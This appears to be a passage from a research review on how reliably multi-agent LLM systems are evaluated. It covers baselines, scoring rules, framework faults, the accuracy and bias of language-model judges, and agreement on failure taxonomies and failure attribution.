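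Tran and Kiela also reworded the questions. Swapping a few stock phrases lowered the score of a sequential team of Qwen3-30B agents from 22.9% to 20.4%. Having a model completely rephrase each question raised the score of a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent from 33.1% to 35.8%. They suspect that the models had memorised or overfitted to the original questions.

Developers also tune prompts for the model they use. Huang and colleagues compared two methods for writing code and found that EvoMAC did best with GPT-4o-mini, the model its developers had mainly used, while MapCoder did best with Llama 3.3 70B. They suggest prompt tuning as the reason. If they are right, running all methods on the same new model can favor those whose prompts were written for a similar model.

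### The rule that reads the answer

Even with fixed reference answers, the scoring rule can change which system comes first. Huang and colleagues scored the same methods' answers to maths problems with five rules. AgentVerse scored 79.0% when a language model extracted the final answer and compared it with the reference, but 25.6% under a rule that matches strings of text. Switching from the language-model rule to the string rule that DyLAN's developers had used moved MAV from first place to tenth and DyLAN from fifth to third.

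In a manual check, the two scoring methods based on language models agreed with human graders on more than 98% of answers, and the best string rule on only 65%. String rules fail when a correct answer is in a form they weren't written to handle, such as a full sentence instead of a bare number. This will happen more often with systems whose last agent writes a summary than with those whose last agent writes only the answer, so the error differs between systems and distorts the ranking.

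### The single-agent baseline

Whether a team of agents improves accuracy depends on the baseline. The easiest one to beat is a single greedy pass, meaning one answer from one model at temperature 0. A harder one is a majority vote over several answers that the same model produces independently. If a team beats the greedy pass but not the vote, its lead may come from the extra attempts rather than from communication between agents.

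In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined how much the choice of baseline matters in nine published studies. Five of them reported both a greedy pass and a repeated-sampling baseline, such as a vote, which gave 318 comparisons. The multi-agent team beat the greedy pass in 123 of these, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat repeated sampling.

Many of the 53 leads that did not survive were doubtful from the start. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimates that only 15 of them had beaten the greedy pass by more than noise would explain, or between 11 and 25 depending on how strongly the paired results correlate. The other 70 of the 123 leads survived.

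One of the nine studies, *Debate or Vote* by Choi and colleagues (2025), shows the effect. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single run scored 67.0%, a debate between five agents scored 71.5%, and a plain vote among five answers scored 74.7%. The vote used the answers that the agents gave before debating, so it necessarily took less compute than the debate. The gain over a single run came from having five answers, and the debate then lost about 3 points of it.

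This example also shows why Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule for fair comparisons. To show that communication helps, a team must beat a baseline that had at least as many resources, while a baseline that does as well with no more resources is enough to show that it doesn't. Matching a debate's resources usually means giving the baseline many more samples than the team has agents, because the agents read each other's messages. By this rule, 51 of the 516 team configurations in the nine studies were ahead, 356 were not, and the data were insufficient to classify the other 109.

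These counts don't measure how often coordination helps in the literature as a whole. Six of the nine studies were designed to test claims about multi-agent systems sceptically, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations. Many comparisons also share a baseline, so an unlucky baseline run would skew several of them at once.

Picking the best of several team designs also inflates these comparisons. In a simulation with 20 designs, none truly better than the baseline, failing to account for the search led to a false claim of improvement 24.6% of the time.

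### Equal thinking

Tran and Kiela gave the single agent and the team the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model spends on reasoning before it answers. They tested five team designs with four models on FRAMES and on the hardest MuSiQue questions. The table gives the average accuracy over the eight combinations of model and benchmark, with the best team design at each limit.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Best team design |
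|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% (debate) |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% (debate) |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% (debate) |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% (debate) |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% (debate) |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% (parallel roles) |

With a budget of 100 thinking tokens, neither the single agent nor the multi-agent team has room for useful reasoning. The team may have done better at that budget because its agents could still reason in their messages, which don't count as thinking. From 500 tokens on, the single agent does as well or slightly better.

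The single agent's lead was clearest over the sequential team, in which a planner divides the question into steps and notes pass from one agent to the next. In a paired comparison based on the published counts for Gemini 2.5 Flash at the 1,000-token limit, only the single agent was right on 124 of 1,175 MuSiQue questions, and only the team was right on 72. The single agent therefore led by 4.4 percentage points, or 3.7 standard errors. With Qwen3-30B, the counts were 96 and 60, a lead of 2.9 standard errors. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, at least on these questions.

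Although the limits were equal, Gemini's visible reasoning averaged about 260 tokens for the single agent and 530 for the team. If anything, this strengthens the result, since the team did worse despite producing about twice as much visible reasoning.

These questions tested world knowledge without tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025), published in a journal in 2026 as *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration*, covers agents that act. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi took 18 comparisons from it, on fixing software and working in a command line, in which the team and the single agent had the same step limit. The team was ahead in 5 and trailed by 4.2 points on average. He also notes that the benefit of a team levelled off once a single agent solved about 45% of the tasks. Among the nine studies, positive results were more common where agents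 could search for information in parallel than where each step of a plan depended on the one before.

### When agents hold different information

Tran and Kiela make the theoretical case against teams using the data processing inequality. The theorem implies that if C is everything a single agent can read and M is a set of messages written from C, then M contains no more information about the correct answer than C does. An ideal reader of C would therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of M.

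The argument assumes an ideal reader, which real models are not. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the words in the context with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the sequential team of Qwen3-30B agents overtook it, perhaps because working in steps helped to filter out the random words. The argument also assumes that one agent can read everything. In many organisations it can't, because the records are confidential, belong to different departments or are too long.

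Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested the second case with 200 puzzles in which five agents choose among four candidates. All five agents see the same four clues, which favour the wrong candidate. Each also sees two of six further clues, which favour the right one. An agent that relies only on its own clues will usually choose wrongly, but the agents could find the right candidate by sharing their private clues.

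| System (Llama 3.1 8B) | Correct |
|---|---|
| Vote among 5 agents that don't communicate | 7.7% |
| Vote among 30 such answers, about as many tokens as the debate | 1.0% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Debate with messages taken from other puzzles | 24.8% |
| Guessing at random | 25.0% |
| One agent that sees all the clues | 92.5% |

The debate clearly beat both votes, so by the fair-comparison rule, communication seems to help. But it did worse than a debate in which every message came from an unrelated puzzle. The traces suggest that the unrelated messages did better because they broke up a false consensus, without adding any useful information. All five agents mentioned their private clues in only 6% of puzzles. When an agent's four colleagues all named the wrong candidate, the agent abandoned that candidate 4% of the time in the real debate and 63% of the time with unrelated messages.

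This result is not strong evidence against communication, even though the task was designed to favour it, because Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024 and newer models may well share their clues. In a smaller experiment, agents that each held part of a programming problem and could check their work scored 8.7 points higher with real messages than with unrelated ones. The 95% interval ran from −1.3 to 18.8 points on 80 problems, so the result is promising but inconclusive. Some tasks, such as the tests of agreement in MAFBench, require communication, because voting cannot make 100 isolated agents settle on a value that none of them knew in advance.

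A multi-agent system can also make a real gain by using an outside check, such as a program's test suite, or by combining models that make different mistakes. The single agent needs access to the same check; otherwise the comparison measures the value of the test suite.

### Faults in software and infrastructure

Some apparent differences between designs come from faults in the software around them. Huang and colleagues attributed 45.0% of the failures of OWL-Roleplaying, a multi-agent assistant, on GAIA to errors in using tools and 36.7% to wrong final answers. They recommend making the tools more stable and improving how agents use them.

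A fault can affect one framework more than another even on a trivial task. Orogat and colleagues asked "What is 2+2?" 50 times through each of several frameworks. Their own minimal framework completed only 46 trials. If a benchmark counted the other four as failures, that framework would score 92% on a question the model can hardly get wrong.

Speed also matters when a benchmark has a time limit. A direct call to GPT-4o-mini typically answered the question in 0.5 seconds, but Concordia, a framework for simulating societies, took 30.6 seconds. In five minutes, an agent could get about 600 such answers directly but fewer than 10 through Concordia. A slow or overloaded machine would also reduce the number of answers, so hardware can affect the score too.

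Reading some traces from each set-up can reveal a bug that repeated runs miss because it corrupts the same kind of message every time. Checking intermediate outputs against a trusted implementation, as Huang and colleagues did, can too. *MASEval* labels errors by origin and excludes failures of the environment or the simulated user from the score. This keeps bugs in the benchmark from lowering agents' scores, but it can also inflate a system's score if its own behaviour makes those failures more likely, for example by flooding a tool with requests.

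### Is the framework part of what is being tested?

One could argue that these differences are part of the result rather than noise, because a buyer of a multi-agent system gets the framework, the prompts and the error messages along with the model. On this view, which fits the focus of *MASEval* on complete systems, Haiku's 59.5% in LlamaIndex is the correct score for that product.

A claim about a particular product doesn't require averaging results over other frameworks. A company choosing between two finished systems should test both as they are. It should still record versions and settings, because a framework update can change the product even if the model stays the same.

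Most research papers make broader claims, such as that debate improves reasoning or that a planner helps. A framework is one of many ways to implement such an idea, so a result from a single framework may not carry over to others. Concordia, for example, belongs to a family of frameworks in which agents interact only through a shared environment. The minimal framework that Orogat and colleagues wrote uses the same design and typically answered in about half a second, so the design alone does not explain Concordia's delay.

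Deciding whether to keep default settings is harder. An engineer who noticed GPT-5-mini's 23 retries would probably fix them in an afternoon, so testing the combination at its defaults understates the performance a careful user would get. But if researchers tune only their own system, the results reflect their tuning effort as well as the system's design. A fair comparison tunes every system equally, on tasks that don't count towards the final score.

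## How reliable are language-model judges of multi-agent runs?

A fair comparison between two well-tuned systems can still go wrong when a language model decides which runs passed. Some judges compare a final answer with a reference. Others check for milestones, such as whether the planner asked both workers for the amounts before it changed a customer's order. MultiAgentBench, a benchmark in which teams of agents cooperate or compete, also uses a judge to score how well the agents communicate and plan.

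Judges are more consistent when a question has a fixed answer. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, had three small open models judge the same answers 100 times each. They measured consistency with McDonald's omega, which is 1 if the repeated verdicts contain no random variation. Omega was about 0.99 when the judges marked answers as correct or incorrect against a reference, but ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 at temperatures above 0 when they picked the best of five answers. Newer judges are probably more consistent on both tasks. But good communication has no reference answer, so a judge's scores for it are likely to vary more than its verdicts on a final answer.

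### Long traces and plausible failures

A judge of a whole run may have to read every message and tool result from several agents. If the trace is too long or too expensive to read in full, the judge has to give up detail or coverage. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, using 931 runs by single agents operating Android phones. At about the same cost, a GPT-5-mini judge was right on 91.2% of runs when it saw 16 fairly sharp screenshots and on 86.6% when it saw 192 blurry ones.

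With several speakers, a false claim can also look better supported than it is. Suppose the returns worker reports that it has issued Mei Davis's refund, the planner repeats this, and the simulated customer thanks them. The trace now contains three messages that imply a refund, even if the tool call failed. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for single agents that work with images and tools, instructs its judge to trust tool results and the database but not the agent's own claims.

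Judges can also fail to tell which speaker made a mistake. *MM-ToolSandBox* uses a separate judge to check whether the simulated user behaved properly. In 100 traces, a human annotator found ten in which the user had failed. The judge caught four of these and wrongly flagged 17 others. The ranking of agents stayed the same when the researchers dropped all the runs this judge had flagged, but that is weak evidence that user errors don't affect the ranking, because the judge misses most of them.

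*MAESTRO* found that in about 75% of failures, the system gave no error message and instead returned a wrong or vague answer that looked finished. GPT-4o-mini graded these runs, so the count leaves out any failure plausible enough for it to grade as a success.

A failed run can also contain the right answer. In one of the *MAESTRO* systems, one agent kept finding the correct answer, but a plan-revising agent kept rejecting it until time ran out. The judge with information from the live run correctly recorded a failure, but a judge that reads only the stored text may record a success because that text contains the correct answer. A stronger model wouldn't necessarily fix this, since the judge also needs information about how the run ended.

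### Judging the same trace twice

A language-model judge can give different verdicts on the same trace, disagree with other judges, or be wrong. Averaging a judge's repeated verdicts helps only with the first problem.

To measure how much a judge's grades vary, researchers can store a set of runs and have the judge grade them again. Ma and colleagues did this for the 258 tasks in *MM-ToolSandBox*, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. They also repeated the whole benchmark three times with new runs. The table gives the standard deviation of the pass rate in percentage points.

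| Agent | Same runs, judged three times | Three sets of new runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.95 | 1.21 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

If verdicts on different traces vary independently, a standard deviation of 0.95 points means two readings by the judge differ on about 12 of the 258 traces, or 5%. Most of these differences cancel out in the total.

New runs also have to be judged, so the right-hand column includes judge noise. For GPT-5.4 and the simulated user, subtracting the judge's variance leaves a standard deviation of √(1.21² − 0.95²), or about 0.75 points, for the runs. The judge would then account for more of the variance than the runs. For Kimi, the same subtraction gives a negative variance, which is impossible. Three repeats are too few to separate the two sources of noise reliably, but the design is sound and would work equally well for stored traces from a team of agents. None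 of the multi-agent studies described so far separates them this way.

A reliable split between judge variance and run variance would also help researchers decide how many times to judge each run. The rule for dividing a budget between tasks and runs applies here too, and gives about √(cJ/R) readings per run, where c is the cost of a run relative to one reading, J is the variance from the judge and R is the variance from the runs. With equal variances and c = 10, that is about three readings.

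Judges contradict themselves much more on some text tasks. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each and measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. When the models checked whether a summary was consistent with an article, alpha ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. When they chose the better of two chatbot conversations, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict all three times for only 61.3% of the conversation pairs.

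Taking the majority of the three verdicts raised accuracy on the summaries from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3. These figures average sensitivity and specificity, so guessing would score 50%. With sampling turned off, accuracy was 58.4% for Llama and 79.2% for Qwen3. These drops are smaller than the standard deviation between single runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling hurts accuracy, but it seems safer to conclude that it makes a judge repeatable without making it more accurate.

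Temperature 0 can make a judge look more certain than it is. A judge that would pass a trace 60% of the time at temperature 1 may pass it every time at temperature 0, although a small change in the prompt could reverse the verdict. In the experiments by Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, omega was exactly 1 at temperature 0 for every model because all 100 verdicts were the same. Hosted judges may not be repeatable even at temperature 0. When Wang and colleagues ran judges three times at that setting on 100 phone traces, the standard deviation of their quality scores was as high as 4 points for some models.

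### Two judges, one set of traces

For *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma and colleagues also had judges from three model families grade the same runs with the same instructions. The table gives the pass rates for four of the ten agents.

| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3 Flash as judge | Qwen 3.5 397B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8% | 53.5% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.5% | 46.4% | 47.2% |
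| Qwen 3.5 27B | 34.9% | 39.5% | 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.7% | 36.8% | 36.8% |

All three judges put Claude Opus 4.5 first, and their rankings of the ten agents correlate at 0.95 to 0.99. But even when rank correlation is high, particular comparisons can change a lot between judges. GPT-5.4 leads Qwen 3.5 27B by almost 7 points with two of the judges, and the lead disappears when Qwen 3.5 is the judge.

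The Qwen judge may give higher scores than the Gemini judge because it favours agents from its own family. It scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher on average than the Gemini judge did, and other agents only 1.3 points higher. Most of that 1.3-point average comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which gained 5 points, so a shared family can't be the only reason for the higher scores. The researchers found no sign that the Sonnet judge favours Claude agents.

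Judges can agree that a run failed and still describe the failure differently. Ma and colleagues gave three judges the final answers from *MAESTRO* runs, along with the correct answers and a fixed list of failure types. The judges often agreed on whether an answer was right. But when a system apologised that its tools couldn't find the country in question, gpt-oss-120b classed this as an empty answer and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a wrong fact. The list had no category for refusals, so the disagreement may be due to the categories as much as to the judges. (The same problem affects judges that look for the cause of a failure.)

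A single measurement of agreement between judges can also be unreliable if each judge is noisy. When Schroeder and Wood-Doughty compared their three models' verdicts 100 times on the same questions, agreement ranged from 0.17 to 1.00, although half the values fell between about 0.40 and 0.47.

### Judges against people

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires trusted labels. For *MM-ToolSandBox*, three experts labelled the same 100 traces, and the majority vote set the reference label. The majority passed 44 traces. Sensitivity is the share of these 44 that a judge also passed, and specificity is the share of the other 56 that it failed.

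| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 86% | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.93 | 0.82 | 87% | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.84 | 84% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 80% | 0.58 |

Sonnet and Qwen agree with people about equally often, but Sonnet mostly errs by failing good runs and Qwen by passing bad ones. Ma and colleagues prefer Sonnet because its passes are trustworthy, and they describe its scores as a lower bound.

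The scoring rule may explain part of the strictness. A run passes only if the judge passes it on five separate points, such as whether the agent followed every instruction and avoided side effects. If a judge wrongly failed each point 6% of the time, independently, it would fail about 27% of good runs, which is Sonnet's rate. A judge that checks a long list of milestones, all of which must be met, could be too strict for the same reason.

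Judges of phone agents had a similar range of accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested each of six judging methods with five models, and the 30 resulting judges agreed with human labels on 76.4% to 90.9% of runs. A simple prompt with evenly spaced screenshots came within 1.2 points of the best method for every model, so more elaborate methods did not reliably help.

Human labels are also uncertain. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88% of the phone runs and 89% of the *MM-ToolSandBox* traces. Annotators agree less on vaguer qualities. For one set of news summaries discussed by Haldar and Hockenmaier, agreement between experts, measured by alpha, was 0.80 for factual consistency but only 0.40 for relevance. Agreement may also be low for communication and planning scores. If so, a judge could differ from one expert no more than another expert would.

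### How judge errors change a score

Suppose a system truly passes a share p of its tasks. The judge passes most of the true successes and, by mistake, some of the failures, so the reported score is

p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 gives a system with a true pass rate of 40% a score of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54%. It gives a system with a true pass rate of 60% a score of 66%. The 20-point gap shrinks to 12 points because the judge multiplies every gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.6 here. Detecting a 12-point gap takes about 2.8 times as many tasks as detecting a 20-point gap.

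Now suppose that the judge finds a newer system's failures harder to spot, and its specificity falls to 0.6 for that system.

| True pass rate | Score at specificity 0.7 | Score at specificity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 54% | 60% |
| 60% | 66% | 70% |

If the newer system still truly passes 40% of tasks, its score rises from 54% to 60% without any improvement. That 6-point rise is half of what a real 20-point gain would produce with an unchanged judge.

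There is some evidence that failures become more plausible as models improve. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters didn't carry out the main action in 51% of its failures. For Claude Opus 4.5 the share was 23.5%, and in 53% of its failures it followed the right steps but got a fact wrong, typically by misreading an image. A judge could easily miss a misread number in an orderly trace. These categories come from the judge's own verdicts, though, so they don't measure how often it missed such errors.

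If a judge's error rates are the same for every system, its scores are biased but still put the systems in the right order on average. Wang and colleagues compared their judges' rankings with human rankings for 24 combinations of agent model and benchmark. One lenient judge had a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.60. Its estimates of success rates were off by 17 points on average, but its ranking still correlated at 0.92 with the human ranking. For a strict judge with almost the same overall accuracy (sensitivity 0.67, specificity 0.93), the correlation was only 0.69. With constant error rates, both judges should have preserved the order about equally well, so the strict judge's error rates probably varied more between agents.

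Across all 30 judges, accuracy correlated at 0.89 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.92) with how well a judge reproduced the human ranking. Part of this correlation is expected, because Wang and colleagues computed both figures from the same traces and labels, and a judge that makes fewer errors on those traces will usually reproduce their success rates better. The true success rates also ranged from 14% to 89%, which makes ranking easy, so a judge could do well on this test and still fail to separate two systems that differ by 5 percentage points.

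### Correcting a score with human labels

If we know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, we can work backwards from the reported score to the true pass rate:

true pass rate = (score + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the 54% score, this gives (0.54 − 0.3)/0.6 = 40%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

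Correcting a success rate for the judge's errors removes bias but adds uncertainty. Suppose a judge marks 54 of 100 runs as successes, and researchers estimate its error rates from human labels for another 50 successes and 50 failures. The standard error of the success rate is 5 points before the correction and about 11 points after it. Even with unlimited runs, it would not fall below about 7 points, because the judge's error rates would still be uncertain.

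We can apply the formula to the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 in *MM-ToolSandBox*, using the error rates from the 100 labelled traces.

| Judge | Reported score | Corrected score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% | 65% | 8 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.5% | 55% | 7 points |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 58.5% | 54% | 6 points |

All three judges graded the same runs, so a perfect correction would give the same score for each. The corrected scores still differ by 11 points, slightly more than the uncorrected scores did, and the strictest judge's score is now the highest. The labelled sample may be too small. It also mixes five agents, with only 20 traces from Opus, and the judges' error rates on Opus may differ from their average.

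Correction can increase a false gain between systems when the judge's error rates have changed. In the example above, the newer system truly passes 40% of tasks but scores 60%. Researchers who apply the old specificity of 0.7 will get a corrected score of (0.60 − 0.3)/0.6 = 50%, which increases the false gain from 6 points to 10. The formula also gives unstable estimates when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because it then divides by a number near zero.

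The safest remedy is to have people label a fresh random sample of runs from each system, but the judge then contributes less to the estimate. If people label 100 random runs from a system with a true pass rate of 40%, the labels alone give a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. Optimally combining them with the judge's verdicts on a very large number of further runs lowers the error only to about 4.0 points. A judge that matched people as closely as Sonnet did would reduce the error roughly as much as doubling the number of human labels.

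### Panels of judges

A panel takes the majority verdict of several judges. If three judges each have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and their errors are independent, the panel's sensitivity is 0.97 and its specificity is 0.78. Systems with true pass rates of 40% and 60% would then score about 52% and 67%. The gap between them is 15 points, compared with 12 under a single judge and a true gap of 20. As with votes among agents, a panel does worse than a single judge on failures that each judge usually misses.

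Real judges also share many errors, especially if they use the same model. Wang and colleagues looked for phone runs that at least four of five published judging methods got wrong. They found 48 when all the methods used GPT-5-mini and 78 when they used Qwen2.5-VL-72B. If the errors were independent, we would expect about three and four. A panel that varies only the prompt or the method would therefore leave many errors uncorrected.

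Combining judges from different models is more promising. The GPT-5-mini judges misjudged 48 runs, 30 of which were successes that they marked as failures. The Qwen judges misjudged 78 runs, and 71 of those were failures that they marked as successes. In many of these, the agent had ignored a condition, such as finding the *nearest* car park. The two sets of judges had only 22 errors in common. A benchmark that sent cases to a person whenever two such judges disagreed would probably catch most of the other errors. It would still miss the 22 shared ones, including 17 failures that both sets of judges marked as successes.

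### Programmatic checks

As in τ-bench, a program that compares the final state with the expected one gives repeatable results but can still be wrong. On 205 phone runs from the AndroidWorld benchmark, the built-in checking program agreed with human labels on 94.6% and a GPT-5-mini judge agreed on 92.2%, a difference of only five runs.

Checks of the final state also measure something different from a judge's verdict. *MM-ToolSandBox* gives partial credit for a database that is close to the expected one. GPT-5.4 scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on this measure (0.865 against 0.848), but the Sonnet judge puts Opus 7 points ahead. The judge also failed about half of the runs with a database score of at least 0.8. *MM-ToolSandBox* attributes this to errors that lower the database score only slightly, such as one wrong field or an extra entry. The judge's strictness probably explains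 some of these failures, since it failed 27% of the runs that people passed.

A benchmark can use a program wherever the state is enough to determine the answer and leave only the remaining questions to a judge. In Mei Davis's case, the database shows whether the return went through, so the judge only has to decide whether she agreed to it first. That question has a fixed answer and concerns a small part of the trace. A market report has no such state to check, but a program can still check whether its figures match the source data.

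## How reliable are measures of how well a multi-agent system is understood?

A judge can correctly mark Mei Davis's run as failed without explaining why it failed. Three main methods measure whether anyone can explain a failure. The first labels each failed trace with types of failure, such as an agent ignoring another agent's message. The second, failure attribution, names the agent and step at fault. The third tests whether somebody can predict or explain the system's behaviour, for example by showing a reader half a trace and asking what the planner will do next.

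Measures of labelling and attribution score how often a language model reproduces labels supplied by people. A high score shows that the model labels traces as an expert would, but not that a developer who reads its labels understands the system better. The third kind of measure could test comprehension directly, but none of the studies below tries it with human readers. Tools for such readers do exist. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites AGDebugger, which developers use to inspect agents' messages. The studies' only evidence about human understanding comes from the labelling process, where they report how long the experts took, how sure they were and how often they agreed.

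### Agreement on failure types

Cemri and colleagues built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a list of 14 failure types that include repeating a step, losing the conversation history and failing to ask for clarification. They developed it by analysing seven frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. On systems that weren't used to build the list, human agreement was 0.79.

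A kappa of 0.88 is high, but it comes from only 15 traces. With 14 types, each annotator makes 210 yes-or-no decisions. If each type occurs in a fifth of the traces, a kappa of 0.88 means that two annotators disagree on about eight of those decisions. The 95% interval then runs from about 0.80 to 0.96, and it should be wider because decisions about the same trace are related. The sample also provides little evidence about agreement on any single type, since each would occur in only three traces.

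Most of the labels in the published collection come from a model. Cemri and colleagues used a model annotator to label 1,642 traces. OpenAI's o1 agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.77, about as well as people agree with each other on new systems. An annotator with this level of agreement can still make large errors on rare types. Suppose a type occurs in 5% of traces, and the annotator catches 80% of these cases but also reports the type in 5% of the other traces. It will report the type in nearly 9% of all traces, and more than half of those reports will be false.

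The list also fits some designs better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST came from systems whose agents share a workspace and an orchestrator (an agent or program that directs the others). Three of its failure types (loss of conversation history, conversation resets and repeated steps) don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. MAST has no type for other problems that agents with separate contexts have, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed skill. If developers move from shared to separate contexts, some MAST failures will disappear from the counts even if the systems fail just as often.

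Experts can also disagree much more than the MAST figures suggest. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of two copies of a model half of a puzzle and let them talk. The researchers asked four yes-or-no questions about each conversation. Four experts answered these questions for 100 conversations, using a shared guideline with worked examples. The table gives the experts' agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and compares a language-model judge's answers with the experts' majority answers.

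| Question about the conversation | Agreement among four experts | Judge vs expert majority |
|---|---|---|
| Does every claim come from what an agent was shown or told? | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Did either agent ask the other for a specific fact? | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Did they combine both halves before deciding? | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Did the receiving agent recompute the answer? | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The first question is the hardest because an expert has to check every value in a long transcript, and experts differ on how small an invention still counts. The judge agrees better with the majority than the experts do with one another, which Sun and colleagues explain by noting that a majority vote averages out individual differences. The standard formula for averaged ratings supports this explanation. When raters agree pairwise at 0.40, it gives an agreement of about 0.73 between two panels of four, so the judge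 is about as close to this panel as a second panel would be. A study with only one expert per trace would have much noisier reference labels.

### Labels given in hindsight

Models can match people quite well on debates too. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, used models to build a list of failure types from 3,211 failed debates. Three people annotated each of 200 failed debates, first describing the problems in their own words without seeing the list. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of the list's detailed labels. This is a good check because annotators who see a list first may notice only what is on it.

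The automatic labels had a micro-F1 of 0.91 on the six broad categories and 0.84 on the detailed ones, measured against human labels after the annotators had settled their disagreements. Micro-F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of right labels that the model finds, pooled over all traces. The 0.91 is less impressive than it looks because a program that gave every trace the same three common labels would score roughly 0.7. Failures to recover from a mistake appear in 94.9% of the traces, and failures of consensus in 83.4%.

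Repeated labelling was less stable. Two model runs with nearly identical definitions labelled 304 debates for premature consensus, where agents agree before checking the answer. Their labels matched on 81.2% of debates (kappa 0.62). When both runs found premature consensus, they marked the same starting round in 80.6% of cases.

A larger concern is that a labeller who knows that a run failed may look harder for faults, or see ordinary behaviour as a fault. Pitre and colleagues compared failed debates with 500 successful ones and found premature consensus in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes. But the prompt for failed debates presupposed a failure, while the prompt for successful debates did not reveal the outcome.

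Another part of the same study suggests how much knowing the outcome might affect the labels. GPT-6 Luna labelled 304 debates without knowing how any of them had ended. The debates were in pairs on the same question, one ending correctly and the other incorrectly. The model found premature consensus in 134 debates, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones. Hindsight may not explain the whole change from the first comparison, because the labelling model, the definition and the selection of debates also differed. Still, the evidence that premature consensus causes failures is much weaker than the 71% and 20% suggest.

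Some labels are defined partly by the outcome. In the original list, "failed recovery after disagreement" refers to the correct final answer, so it will be more common in debates that ended wrongly. Pitre and colleagues had to write a new definition before they could apply the label without knowing the outcome.

### Finding the decisive error

Developers also need to know where to look for the cause of a failure, which they can't learn from its type alone. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) address this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks come from GAIA and from AssistantBench, another benchmark of realistic questions. An algorithm generated all but one of the systems, assembling a team of agents for each question. The exception is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents.

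The reference answer is the earliest decisive error. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step. If the planner and the worker both made decisive errors, the blame goes to the agent whose error came first.

Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, or 27 minutes per failure. Each expert first labelled a third of the failures and marked the labels they were unsure about, between 15% and 30% of them. The three then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, and checked one another's remaining labels. Their agreement after discussion doesn't show that a different group of experts would reach the same answers.

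Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for a language model to find the error. The model can read the whole trace at once and name the agent and step, read one step at a time and stop at the first apparent mistake, or do a binary search, repeatedly deciding which half of the remaining trace contains the error. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy when it was also given the correct answer to the question.

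| Method | Generated teams, agent | Generated teams, step | Magentic-One, agent | Magentic-One, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole trace at once | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| One step at a time | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |

The headline results, 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, come from different methods. Both are averaged over the two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer. Reading the whole trace identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 8.7% of the time, while reading one step at a time identified the right step 14.2% of the time but the right agent only 32% of the time.

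The step results for Magentic-One differ by too few correct answers to rank the methods reliably. The percentages correspond to 57 or 58 traces, so 7.0% is four correct answers and 5.3% is three, while random guessing would get two or three. Combining two methods raised step accuracy to 12.3%, or about seven correct answers, but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the whole trace once. Reasoning models did not reliably help. OpenAI's o1 identified the correct step in 13.8% of traces when it read them one step at a time, but it named the right agent less often than GPT-4o when both read the whole trace.

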